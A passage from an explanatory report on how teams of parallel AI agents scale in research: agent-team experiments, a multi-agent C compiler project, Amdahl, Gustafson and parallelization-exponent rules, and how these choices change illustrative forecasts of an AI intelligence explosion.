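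Kim and colleagues found that reasoning turns rose from 7 for a single agent to 44 for a hybrid team. Their fitted curve implies that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. When they tried teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models, the weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger model's decentralised teams did best with fewer.

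Teams can grow much larger if each agent has its own budget. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. They tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, a document converter. One agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so the first 127 extra agents added 17 points and the next 896 added about 4.

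Larger teams also reached the same level sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the one-hour check, and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents needed about a third of the time. The agents had no manager. They announced their plans in a shared record and settled overlaps by message. In the largest team, some agents specialised in merging others' work. The agents reorganised as the team grew, whereas Gunther's formula assumes that κ stays the same.

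### Splitting one large task: the C compiler

Extra agents may also be useless until someone finds a way to divide the job. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes such a case from early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

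At first, dividing the work was easy. The compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent claimed one by writing a file that marked it as taken. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. Then they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini calls compiling it "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

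Carlini solved this with GCC, an established, reliable compiler. His test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the test could narrow it down further. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those took another method.

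In Amdahl's terms, a single tool turned serial work into parallel work without changing the agents or the goal. But a person had to invent it, and Carlini says most of his effort went into tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. The tool also depended on a working compiler to compare against. Engineers often have such a reference, but researchers looking for an unknown method don't. Even with this reference, the project stalled near the end, when new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked.

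Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that design and long-term care of software matter more now that AI automates the writing of code. Carlini's agents still relied on him for both.

### Human direction and the novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this human contribution limits what parallel agents can do. Jacky Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. He calls a decision *novel* if the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, and writes ν for the share of such decisions. The person has to make these herself. She also has to check the agent's output, correct its errors, and divide the work, and each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision. Her total effort is then

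H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as long needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the sum in brackets, but unless all four terms reach zero, the effort stays proportional to the size of the task. The formula depends on five premises, and Liang explains what happens if each one fails:

| Premise | What happens if it fails |
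|---|---|
| Each decision is independent of the others | One general instruction can settle many decisions. The person has much less to specify, but still nearly in proportion to the task |
| A decision is either novel or routine | The agent gets some novel decisions right. Human effort falls but stays proportional |
| People have to inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can cut checking to a fixed cost |
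| The person knows what she wants at the start | If she only finds out as results come in, agents need her even more. An agent with aims of its own wouldn't need her |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Fewer decisions stay novel, and the effort of specifying them grows much more slowly than the task |

Liang concludes that parallel agents will apply known methods far more widely, much as Gustafson's users run larger jobs on more processors, but that novel decisions will limit progress at the frontier, as the serial fraction does in Amdahl's law. He applies this to an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, the speedup can't exceed ten. Liang says this gives exactly Amodei's range, but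 a tenfold limit means a century of progress takes at least ten years, the slow end of that range.

The argument is weak where it infers that human decisions must be serial. Its first premise makes the decisions independent, so several people could make them at the same time. Liang's calculation for teams allows this, and only coordination overhead keeps the time from falling further. With the illustrative values he chose, a team without AI works fastest with 100 people and takes 100 units of time. If agents make everyone ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The time falls by less than half because each person produces more work that the others have to integrate.

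So Liang's claim that insights must come one after another is a separate assumption. His reason is that each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. He also borrows the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel work helped, laboratories would already have moved thousands of researchers to their hardest problems. Six months later, OpenAI did much the same with its agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Their success supports the use of parallel search, but the agents built on an earlier result, which supports Liang's claim that insights come in sequence.

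Liang says his thesis holds only while agents don't learn during a task, people decide what the work is for, and people have to judge results that machines can't check. He thinks the first condition is the most likely to fail, though in March 2026 he knew of no system that could learn during a task. He thought agents might explore without people in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's October manuscripts suggest that this has begun, although people still have to check the formal statements and judge which results matter.

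AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method makes a small model learn faster, so agents can try many variants without asking anyone. It is much harder for a computer to judge whether the method will work at a larger scale or is worth the next big training run.

A more basic reply to Liang is that with fully automated researchers, nobody would have to explain to an agent what she wants or read what it writes. Liang answers that the AI system would then have to make the novel decisions serially itself, and that only faster thinking would speed them up. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a person's year of such thinking in under four days. But his formula covers what a person has to tell an agent and check, and doesn't describe how AI copies might divide novel thinking among themselves. His conclusion about fully automated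 research therefore assumes that insights are sequential, and he has no measurement of how sequential they are.

The argument fits today's laboratories better. More copies of an agent produce more work for people to review, so this serial part grows with the number of copies, whereas Gustafson assumed it stays fixed. This is how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. Automatic tests reduce the review burden, and dependable AI reviewers could reduce it further. A company that requires human approval for every important change would still have some of that burden, however capable its agents became.

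### Trammell's experiment and the nearest results

Trammell proposes an experiment to test how well automated researchers work in parallel. He would give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed period.

The fixed period matters because historical data mix the effects of duplicated work with those of ideas getting harder to find. In Trammell's experiment, every population would start from the same point, so differences between them would mostly reflect how well the agents work in parallel. The results would show how many agents can be added before extra ones mostly repeat work or create coordination overhead. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that number changes, which is the quantity Trammell's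 growth model needs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest in November, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included machine learning, faster GPU kernels and formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked independently, the benefit soon levelled off. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, and 50 achieved 81% to 100%.

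Wang and colleagues also tried single teams of up to 100 agents that shared a forum. On all four tasks where they tried this, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, as it would beyond the peak in Gunther's law. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams raised the score on each of these tasks, by between 8% and 30%. The ten teams also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average score over all 12 was 27% higher. Working together raised the quality of a typical attempt, and having ten teams gave ten chances of an unusually good one.

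Organising the same agents differently therefore changed how many of them were useful, which is what Trammell wants to measure. On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one. But every task in the test had an automatic scorer, and some scores had a maximum. Two teams of 50 agents both reached the maximum on this task, so the scores could not show any benefit from adding more agents.

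A result closer in subject to Trammell's comes from *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), in which agents tried to improve the training of nanochat. Four agents in parallel did no better than one on this task, although they did better on the three others. On one of those, the average best score rose by 21%, but by only 1.2% in the second half of the run. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus. Teams made further progress after their agents discarded their earlier sessions and started again, which suggests the agents had become stuck on their own earlier ideas.

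How agents share what they learn can matter as much as whether they share it. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents searched for faster kernels and worked on AI research tasks. Teams that shared their experience and gave each agent a specialised role produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those of teams that shared experience without roles. Because the second range has a higher maximum, teams that shared experience without roles must have done worse than independent agents in at least one case.

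*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for the score of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents over 72 hours. The formula was designed to have diminishing returns from both agents and time, and to reach a perfect score with unlimited agents, so it can summarise the data but can't show whether a large population would stop improving or get worse.

None of these experiments gives the number Trammell is looking for. The test on model training used only four agents, and the task in the 1,024-agent test was to rebuild programs that already existed.

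## The exponent that growth models use, and copies against speed

People who model AI takeoff have had to assume a figure for how well researchers work in parallel. Most start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI research as

Pace of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

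R is the amount of research effort, A is the level of AI technology, and δ is a constant. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. The *parallelization exponent* λ reflects how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 1.41, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

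### Why λ is usually below 1

The main reason is duplication. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars by repeating what it already does. A laboratory that does the same research twice gets the same result twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

Projects also differ in promise. If a laboratory gives its most promising projects to its first 1,000 researchers, the next 1,000 get weaker ones. This shortage of good projects would exist on any given day, even if no idea had ever been used up. It is separate from the effect β describes, which is that good ideas run out over the years.

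For human researchers, λ may also reflect effects that have little to do with parallel work. Tom Davidson, who built an early model of AI takeoff in 2023, points out that salaries rise when a field gets more money, so doubling the budget buys less than twice as much labor. The average researcher may also get worse as the field expands. Neither happens with copies of one AI system, so he expects a smaller penalty for AI labor than for human labor. But copies of one system tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

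### Where the values come from

The obvious way to estimate λ is to compare past growth in research effort with past growth in technology. But this gives only the ratio of λ to β. In Jones's formula, the growth rate of the technology is proportional to R^λ divided by A^β. If that rate has been steady, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so

growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort = λ / β

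Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, very roughly estimate this ratio at about 1 for AI, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on improving them have both about tripled each year. A ratio of 1 is consistent with both λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.4, which look the same during years of steady growth. But if automation multiplied research effort by 1,000 overnight, progress would become 1,000 times as fast in the first case and only 16 times as fast in the second. Ideas would also get harder to find much faster in the first case. By the time the technology was ten times better, the pace at any given level of effort would have fallen tenfold, compared with 2.5-fold in the second.

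The values that modellers use are therefore mostly judgments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, though its authors say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the figure. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.5. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, effectively assume 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A commenter on their article used 0.4 as about the harshest value they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

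These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The AI Futures Model applies λ to coding labor alone, while Tadepalli applies it to the combined output of people and AI. Forethought multiplies its λ by 0.5, the share of software progress it attributes to labor rather than computing power, and gets a combined exponent of 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If labor's share stayed at 0.5, the top of that range would imply a λ of 1.2, so the range must also allow for uncertainty about the share.

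The Agensh experiment allows a crude test. On pandoc, 16 times as many agents needed about a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The half-hourly checks make that figure imprecise, and λ may differ for a search for new training methods.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, using AI labor as a cheaper substitute for people. It would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. In Forethought's formula, the last answer alone would be enough to calculate λ, and the first would give λ multiplied by labor's share. But the answers would only be opinions about doublings, whereas automation could multiply the workforce by thousands.

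### Four rules for the same copies

The table applies four rules to growing numbers of copies. The figures are calculated from the formulas using illustrative serial fractions, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Rule | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies | Gain from doubling 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl, s = 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.4% |
| λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 251 | 32% |
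| λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Gustafson, s′ = 0.1 | 9.1 | 900 | about 900,000 | 100% |

With an exponent between 0 and 1, each extra copy adds less than the one before, unlike in Gustafson's law, but the total speedup keeps rising without limit, unlike in Amdahl's. With λ at 0.5, the speedup is smaller than Amdahl's formula gives for fewer than 81 copies, and larger for more than 81.

Amdahl's formula can reproduce any of these numbers if the serial fraction, s, changes. To match λ = 0.5, s would have to be 24% for 10 copies, 3.1% for 1,000 and 0.1% for a million. A model with a constant λ therefore behaves as if the serial fraction kept shrinking as the workforce grew. This may be reasonable if a larger workforce takes on a broader range of projects, or finds better ways to divide them. Trammell argues that the shrinking can't continue indefinitely.

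With a fixed exponent, the speedup from adding researchers also depends only on the factor by which their number grows. When λ is 0.5, going from one researcher to 1,000 multiplies the pace by about 32, and so does going from 4,000 to 4 million. Under Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 10%, the first 4,000 workers already give a speedup of 9.98 out of a maximum of 10, so the remaining millions add almost nothing. Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption that the exponent falls from 0.7 to 0.3 is a compromise between a fixed exponent and Amdahl's law.

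Tadepalli has a more basic objection. Jones's formula measures research as a single quantity, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same formula would let enough copies of a weak AI system replace a strong one. In his own model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, research output can then exceed what people alone would produce by at most

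(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions and the limit is Amdahl's 1/s. With 10% of tasks left to people, that is 10. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370. Amdahl's law is thus the strictest case of a model in which tasks depend on one another, and this limit holds whatever the number of copies.

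### How the AI Futures Model combines labor and computing power

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a model that forecasts when AI will take over all coding and when it will far surpass people at nearly everything. The model builds up research effort in several steps. For each coding task, it adds the hours people work to the hours AI supplies, with AI supplying none until it is capable of that task. It then combines the tasks using a σ of about one third, so coding slows down badly if any of them is neglected. If AI did 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed and people did the rest, total coding labor would rise about 32-fold. This total then goes through the parallelization exponent:

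Serial coding labor = (coding labor)^λ, with λ about 0.5

A company with four times as much coding labor therefore counts as one whose coders all work twice as fast. The 32-fold gain from automating 90% of coding shrinks to 5.6-fold.

The next step combines serial coding labor with the computing power available for experiments:

Experiment throughput = (w × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

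C is computing power, L is serial coding labor, and w is the weight on computing power. The exponent of 0.65 means that computing power has diminishing returns too. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If C stays fixed while L grows without limit, the second term shrinks toward zero and throughput approaches a ceiling that depends on w.

For illustration, suppose w is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. A thousand times as much coding labor becomes 32 times as much serial labor, which raises throughput 4.5 times. A million times as much raises it 13 times, and no amount raises it more than about 88 times. λ alone doesn't impose this ceiling, but the need for computing power does. The model's developers are very unsure how high the ceiling is, and their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2 to 201. Forethought's simpler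 formula has no ceiling because it multiplies powers of labor and computing power. Under that formula, a thousand times the labor raises the pace 7.9 times and a million times raises it 63 times. Cunningham and colleagues know of only one attempt to estimate how well labor and computing power replace each other, and they call it inconclusive.

The AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput by *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The model averages taste over the company's researchers, so adding identical copies doesn't raise it, but a better AI system does. Neither the parallelization exponent nor the shortage of computing power reduces that gain.

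### Thirty copies or thirtyfold speed

Forethought calculates the separate effects of more copies and faster copies in the scenario it put to the five researchers, in which 30 copies replaced each member of staff and thought 30 times as fast. Its formula applies the exponent λ to the number of copies but not to their speed, because one fast worker doesn't duplicate her own work. It then raises both terms to the power of 0.5, labor's share. The extra copies make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, and the extra speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, for a combined factor of 15.

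In this formula, making every copy k times as fast has the same effect as having k^(1/λ) times as many copies. If λ is 0.6, doubling the copies' speed is equivalent to having 3.2 times as many, and if λ is 0.5, it is equivalent to having four times as many. A thirtyfold speedup is equivalent to 900 times as many copies if λ is 0.5.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Eli Lifland, one of the people behind the AI Futures Model, tries to estimate the effect of faster and more numerous researchers without a formula. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip:

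| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
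| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. These researchers experience one calendar year as 50 years, so the comparison gives AutomatedCorp 50 years to work and a fiftieth of NormalCorp's chips.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large in speed as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and larger in staff, so they think it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well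 as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

Forethought's formula gives similar numbers. With its values, NormalCorp's advantage over SlowCorp in speed and staff is a factor of 11, and AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is a factor of 23. The fiftyfold difference in speed accounts for a factor of about 7 in both cases, and the difference in staff accounts for 1.6 in the first and 3.2 in the second. The agreement suggests that the argument depends mostly on speed, but it isn't independent evidence, because both calculations rely on informed guesses.

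The weak point is the assumption that improving on today's research labor helps about as much as worsening it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland defend it by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people, with weaker researchers but similar computing power. To these aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look like full automation. If they argued that faster researchers would hardly help, they would be wrong, at least if SlowCorp does badly. There is no obvious reason to think that returns to faster research start to vanish exactly at human speed.

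The argument shifts the burden of proof, but it can't replace knowledge of how research works. Greenblatt and Lifland agree that experiments could show an asymmetry, and they list several possible ones. A week may be too short for people to get anything done, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that don't imply a matching gain for AutomatedCorp. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks, though they still expect the shorter period to hurt more than the longer one helps. Progress may also depend mostly on the few best researchers, whom SlowCorp loses and NormalCorp already has. And penalties for parallel work probably grow with the number of workers, which is why they made AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times as large as NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only a fifth as large.

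### Objections to the comparison

One critic asked what an 800-person company would do with 625,000 chips per researcher. Companies have adapted their methods to today's ratio of chips to people, the critic argued, so a SlowCorp dropped into the present world would struggle. If the world had always worked this way, SlowCorp would have automated far more of its experiments and learned to train large models in a day, and the critic couldn't guess how well it would do. Greenblatt and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection. They compare it to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but having a hundred times as much hardly improves it. They answer that the computing power available to AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without any input clearly becoming useless. The critic replied that this growth was gradual, so the field had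 time to adapt.

This objection weakens the intuition about SlowCorp more than the conclusion about AutomatedCorp. The critic thinks AutomatedCorp, with so much time to think, could probably adapt its methods.

Another critic doubted that total computing power was the right measure, because researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the final training run. That size has grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments may have grown little. If so, past growth in computing power is weak evidence of how research responds when labor becomes abundant and these experiments don't. The reply was that an automated company could aim for a final run about a thousand times smaller and do many more experiments near that size, giving up a bit more than four years' worth of progress in training methods. The critic agreed that this strategy was plausible but worried,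 like one of Forethought's interviewees, that some methods don't show their value on small models.

Others objected that chips and time aren't interchangeable. Ten times as many chips don't make a training run ten times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 chips could therefore do long sequential experiments over 50 years that SlowCorp's 500 million chips couldn't do in a week, so the comparison makes SlowCorp look worse and AutomatedCorp look better than they should. The reply was to ignore this difference, or to imagine that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times as fast as normal and AutomatedCorp's 50 times as slowly.

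That correction is right, and it weakens AutomatedCorp's position. If a training run takes three calendar months, AutomatedCorp's researchers wait twelve and a half of their own years for the result. In their 50 years, they can do four such runs in a row, the same number as NormalCorp. They can prepare each run far more carefully and do smaller experiments while they wait, but the comparison doesn't measure how much that helps.

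A further comment was about the shape of the research tree, meaning which discoveries depend on which others. Extra or faster workers help little if the tree is deep and narrow, while a wide tree offers ways around any slow step. The commenter suggested testing this with simple models instead of relying on intuition. The reply was that such models would probably add little to the evidence from how parallel AI research already is and what economists have found in other fields. But both kinds of evidence come from workforces of human size. In the search examples, the result depended heavily on the length of the chains, which nobody has measured in AI research.

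One reader thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with a harsh exponent, λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, so AutomatedCorp's advantage would still come mainly from its workers' fiftyfold speed, which the exponent doesn't reduce.

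### Whether faster work should carry the penalty

Many models do apply the duplication penalty to speed, because they raise total research output to λ whether it comes from more researchers or faster work. One reader objected to this in Davidson's 2023 model. Suppose AI takes over coding, which fills half of the research cycle, and the same number of researchers now finish their projects twice as fast. There is no new duplication, but the model treats the gain as if the team had grown. With λ at 0.6, the doubling would count as only a 1.5-fold gain.

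The objection applies to later models too. Tadepalli's formula raises all research output to the power λ, whether it comes from more copies or faster ones. Forethought's model of the feedback loop converts gains in thinking speed into an equivalent number of extra copies. This causes no error if doubling speed counts as a 3.2-fold increase in copies, but counting it as only a doubling of copies would understate the effect of faster thinking. If Forethought's 30 copies at thirtyfold speed counted as 900 copies, they would make progress 7.7 times as fast instead of 15 times.

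The AI Futures Model avoids the problem only if its users enter a parallel uplift rather than a serial one. Its median assumption for early 2026 is that AI raised coding labor 1.8 times, as if there were 1.8 times as many coders, and the model takes the square root of this to get a serial uplift of 1.3. Kwa estimates a serial uplift of 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers, which corresponds to more than six times as much parallel labor in the model. Anyone who entered 2.5 as the parallel figure would get a serial uplift of only 1.6.

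In his reply to critics who thought his penalty too weak, Davidson argued that if copies work badly in parallel, a company can run fewer of them faster on the same chips, and that it gains more from doing so the worse they work in parallel. With λ at 0.5, a million copies at human speed provide 1,000 times as much effective research labor as one human researcher. Ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed do the same total amount of thinking but provide 10,000 times as much effective labor as one human researcher.

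A company can trade copies for speed only up to a point. Running a model faster usually takes more computing power for each word it produces, so ten thousand fast copies may need more chips than a million slow ones. The faster copies would also spend more of their time waiting for experiments. At a hundred times human speed, waiting for a three-month training run would be like a human waiting 25 years.

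## How the choice changes takeoff estimates

Once AI systems do the research, the workforce grows with every improvement it finds, and whether progress speeds up or dies down depends on how much the extra workers help. A small model illustrates how strongly the result depends on the speedup rule, but it uses invented numbers, ignores the computing power that experiments need, and treats all AI progress as one quantity.

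### An illustrative model of the loop

Let A be the quality of a laboratory's AI, measured so that doubling A lets the laboratory run twice as many research copies on the same chips. Let N be the size of the workforce relative to the human staff it replaces, so that N is proportional to A. S(N) is the speedup that this workforce gives under one of the rules. Then

Growth rate of A = g × S(N) × A^(−β)

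where g is the growth rate just before automation, when A is 1, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For Amdahl's law, the whole human staff takes the place of the single worker, so s is the share of its time that goes to steps more workers can't shorten.

Suppose that A doubled every six months before automation, that automation makes the workforce 1,000 times as large overnight, and that β is 0.4. If the speedup stayed the same, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make A about 1,000 times as high:

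| Speedup rule | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation, old pace continues | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| Amdahl, s = 0.1 | 3 weeks | 8.4 months | 2.7 years |
| λ = 0.3 | 24 days | 44 days | 11 months |
| λ = 0.5 | 6 days | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| Gustafson, s′ = 0.1 | 4 hours | 6 minutes | 12 hours |

Under Amdahl's law, growth jumps almost tenfold on the first day and can hardly rise further, because the speedup S never exceeds 1/s. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and extra copies do nothing to offset this, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. The ninth doubling takes more than six months, longer than doublings took before automation, when growing staff and budgets kept the pace steady. A smaller serial fraction makes the jump larger but doesn't prevent the slowdown. With s at 1%, the ten doublings would take about three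 months.

With a constant exponent, S(N) is N^λ and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.3, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. With λ at 0.5, each takes 7% less time, so A would become infinite after 12 weeks, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Under Gustafson's law, the growth rate is roughly proportional to A^(1 − β), so growth accelerates whenever β is below 1. This assumes that every extra project counts fully towards capability. The laboratory runs about 900 times as many projects as its human staff did, and all of them would have to be as promising as the ones the staff would have picked. No two projects could duplicate a finding, and none could depend on another's result. The assumption is unrealistic because it leads to the 12 hours in the table, whereas training a new leading model takes about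 three months.

A modeller can't tell from past growth which row is right, because past growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, the ratio would be the same as in the row for λ = 0.5, but the ten doublings would take about a day instead of six weeks.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

The model assumes the laboratory can use each improvement as soon as someone finds it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drops that assumption and calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. A curve can reach infinity by a given date only if its slope becomes infinite, and the slope is the size of an improvement divided by the time it takes. Finite improvements, however fast they grow, can therefore reach infinity by that date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

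Suppose the laboratory in the illustrative model can use its discoveries only when it finishes training a new model, which happens every three months. With λ at 0.5, A still rises 67-fold in the first three months, about 160-fold in the next three and about 510-fold in the three after that. Progress keeps accelerating, but there is no singularity. The thousandfold improvement now takes up to six months instead of six weeks. Under Amdahl's law, the delay changes almost nothing, because that laboratory has no use for extra copies.

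So the generation time acts as a serial step that repeats in every round. It rules out the most extreme forecasts but leaves room for very fast growth. Forethought also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, for example when each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Any penalty for duplicated work could easily cancel this small benefit.

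Few people who use such models expect AI quality to become infinite. In Forethought's view, progress must slow before the date of the singularity because of something the model leaves out, such as a limit on how good software can get or on how fast a laboratory can train. Such a model can still be useful if it fits the years before that date better than an exponential does.

### Trammell's ceiling that moves

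Amdahl's law has a fixed ceiling and a constant exponent has none. Trammell's model has a ceiling that research can raise. He argues that standard growth models let technology advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once, which he finds implausible. In his model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

Effective research effort = min(raw research effort, parallelization technology)

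*Parallelization technology* is everything that lets people or AI copies divide work, do it simultaneously, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents, which let one project use more computing power productively at once. If a lab has more workers than its tools can support, the surplus workers add nothing until the tools improve.

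Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard result holds, and the loop explodes if it would have done so without a cap.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

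Adding a cap to the illustrative model reproduces the three cases. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and that on the first day the laboratory can make use of only 100 times as many workers as before, a tenth of those it has. The initial speedup is then 10, the same as Amdahl's limit for s = 0.1. The rest depends on how much the cap rises each time A doubles:

| Rise in the cap when A doubles | Trammell's case | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
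|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Standard result | 18 days | 9 days | 4.3 months |
| 87% | Slower explosion | 18 days | 13 days | 5.1 months |
| 74% | Steady growth | 18 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 0% | None (Amdahl) | 3 weeks | 8.4 months | 2.7 years |

A rise of 74% is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. A smaller rise slows progress, and a cap that never moves gives the same result as Amdahl's law. Only two of the three cases eventually lead to a singularity, but over the first thousandfold improvement the three differ by less than two months. For estimating how capable AI will be a year after automation, how high the cap starts and whether it moves at all matter more than which of the three cases holds. If the cap started at 10 times the human workforce instead of 100, every time in the table would be about three times as long.

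Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If so, historical data contain little information about the cap, because the cap rarely limited progress. He accepts that the data can still rule out an explosion. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown more slowly than the effort put into them, the loop will fade on a fixed set of chips, with or without a cap. If quality has grown faster than effort, forecasters also need to know how quickly parallelization technology can improve.

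Nobody has measured that. Copies of an AI system could do the research needed to raise the cap, but that research faces the same limits on parallel work as any other. The experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that better organisation can make more agents useful, but not how long such gains would continue.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument is about the evidence for it, especially for its timing. He also lists ways automation could speed up research without a larger workforce. Each copy could become more intelligent much faster than people do. Copies presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and some growth models suggest that their staying would help progress a great deal. Developers might also eventually make a team of copies more varied in its thinking than a human team.

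The limit on research output in Tadepalli's model rises for a different reason. As AI learns to do more research tasks, the share left to people shrinks. With his value for how well tasks can replace one another, halving the human share raises the limit about sixfold, compared with twofold under Amdahl's law. But research approaches the limit only if there is enough AI labor, which comes from efficiency improvements that let a laboratory run more copies on the same chips. Tadepalli compares these improvements to population growth in an economy, because a fixed number of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Capability has to improve too, or the extra copies will be held up by the tasks that only people can do.

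### Forethought's forecast

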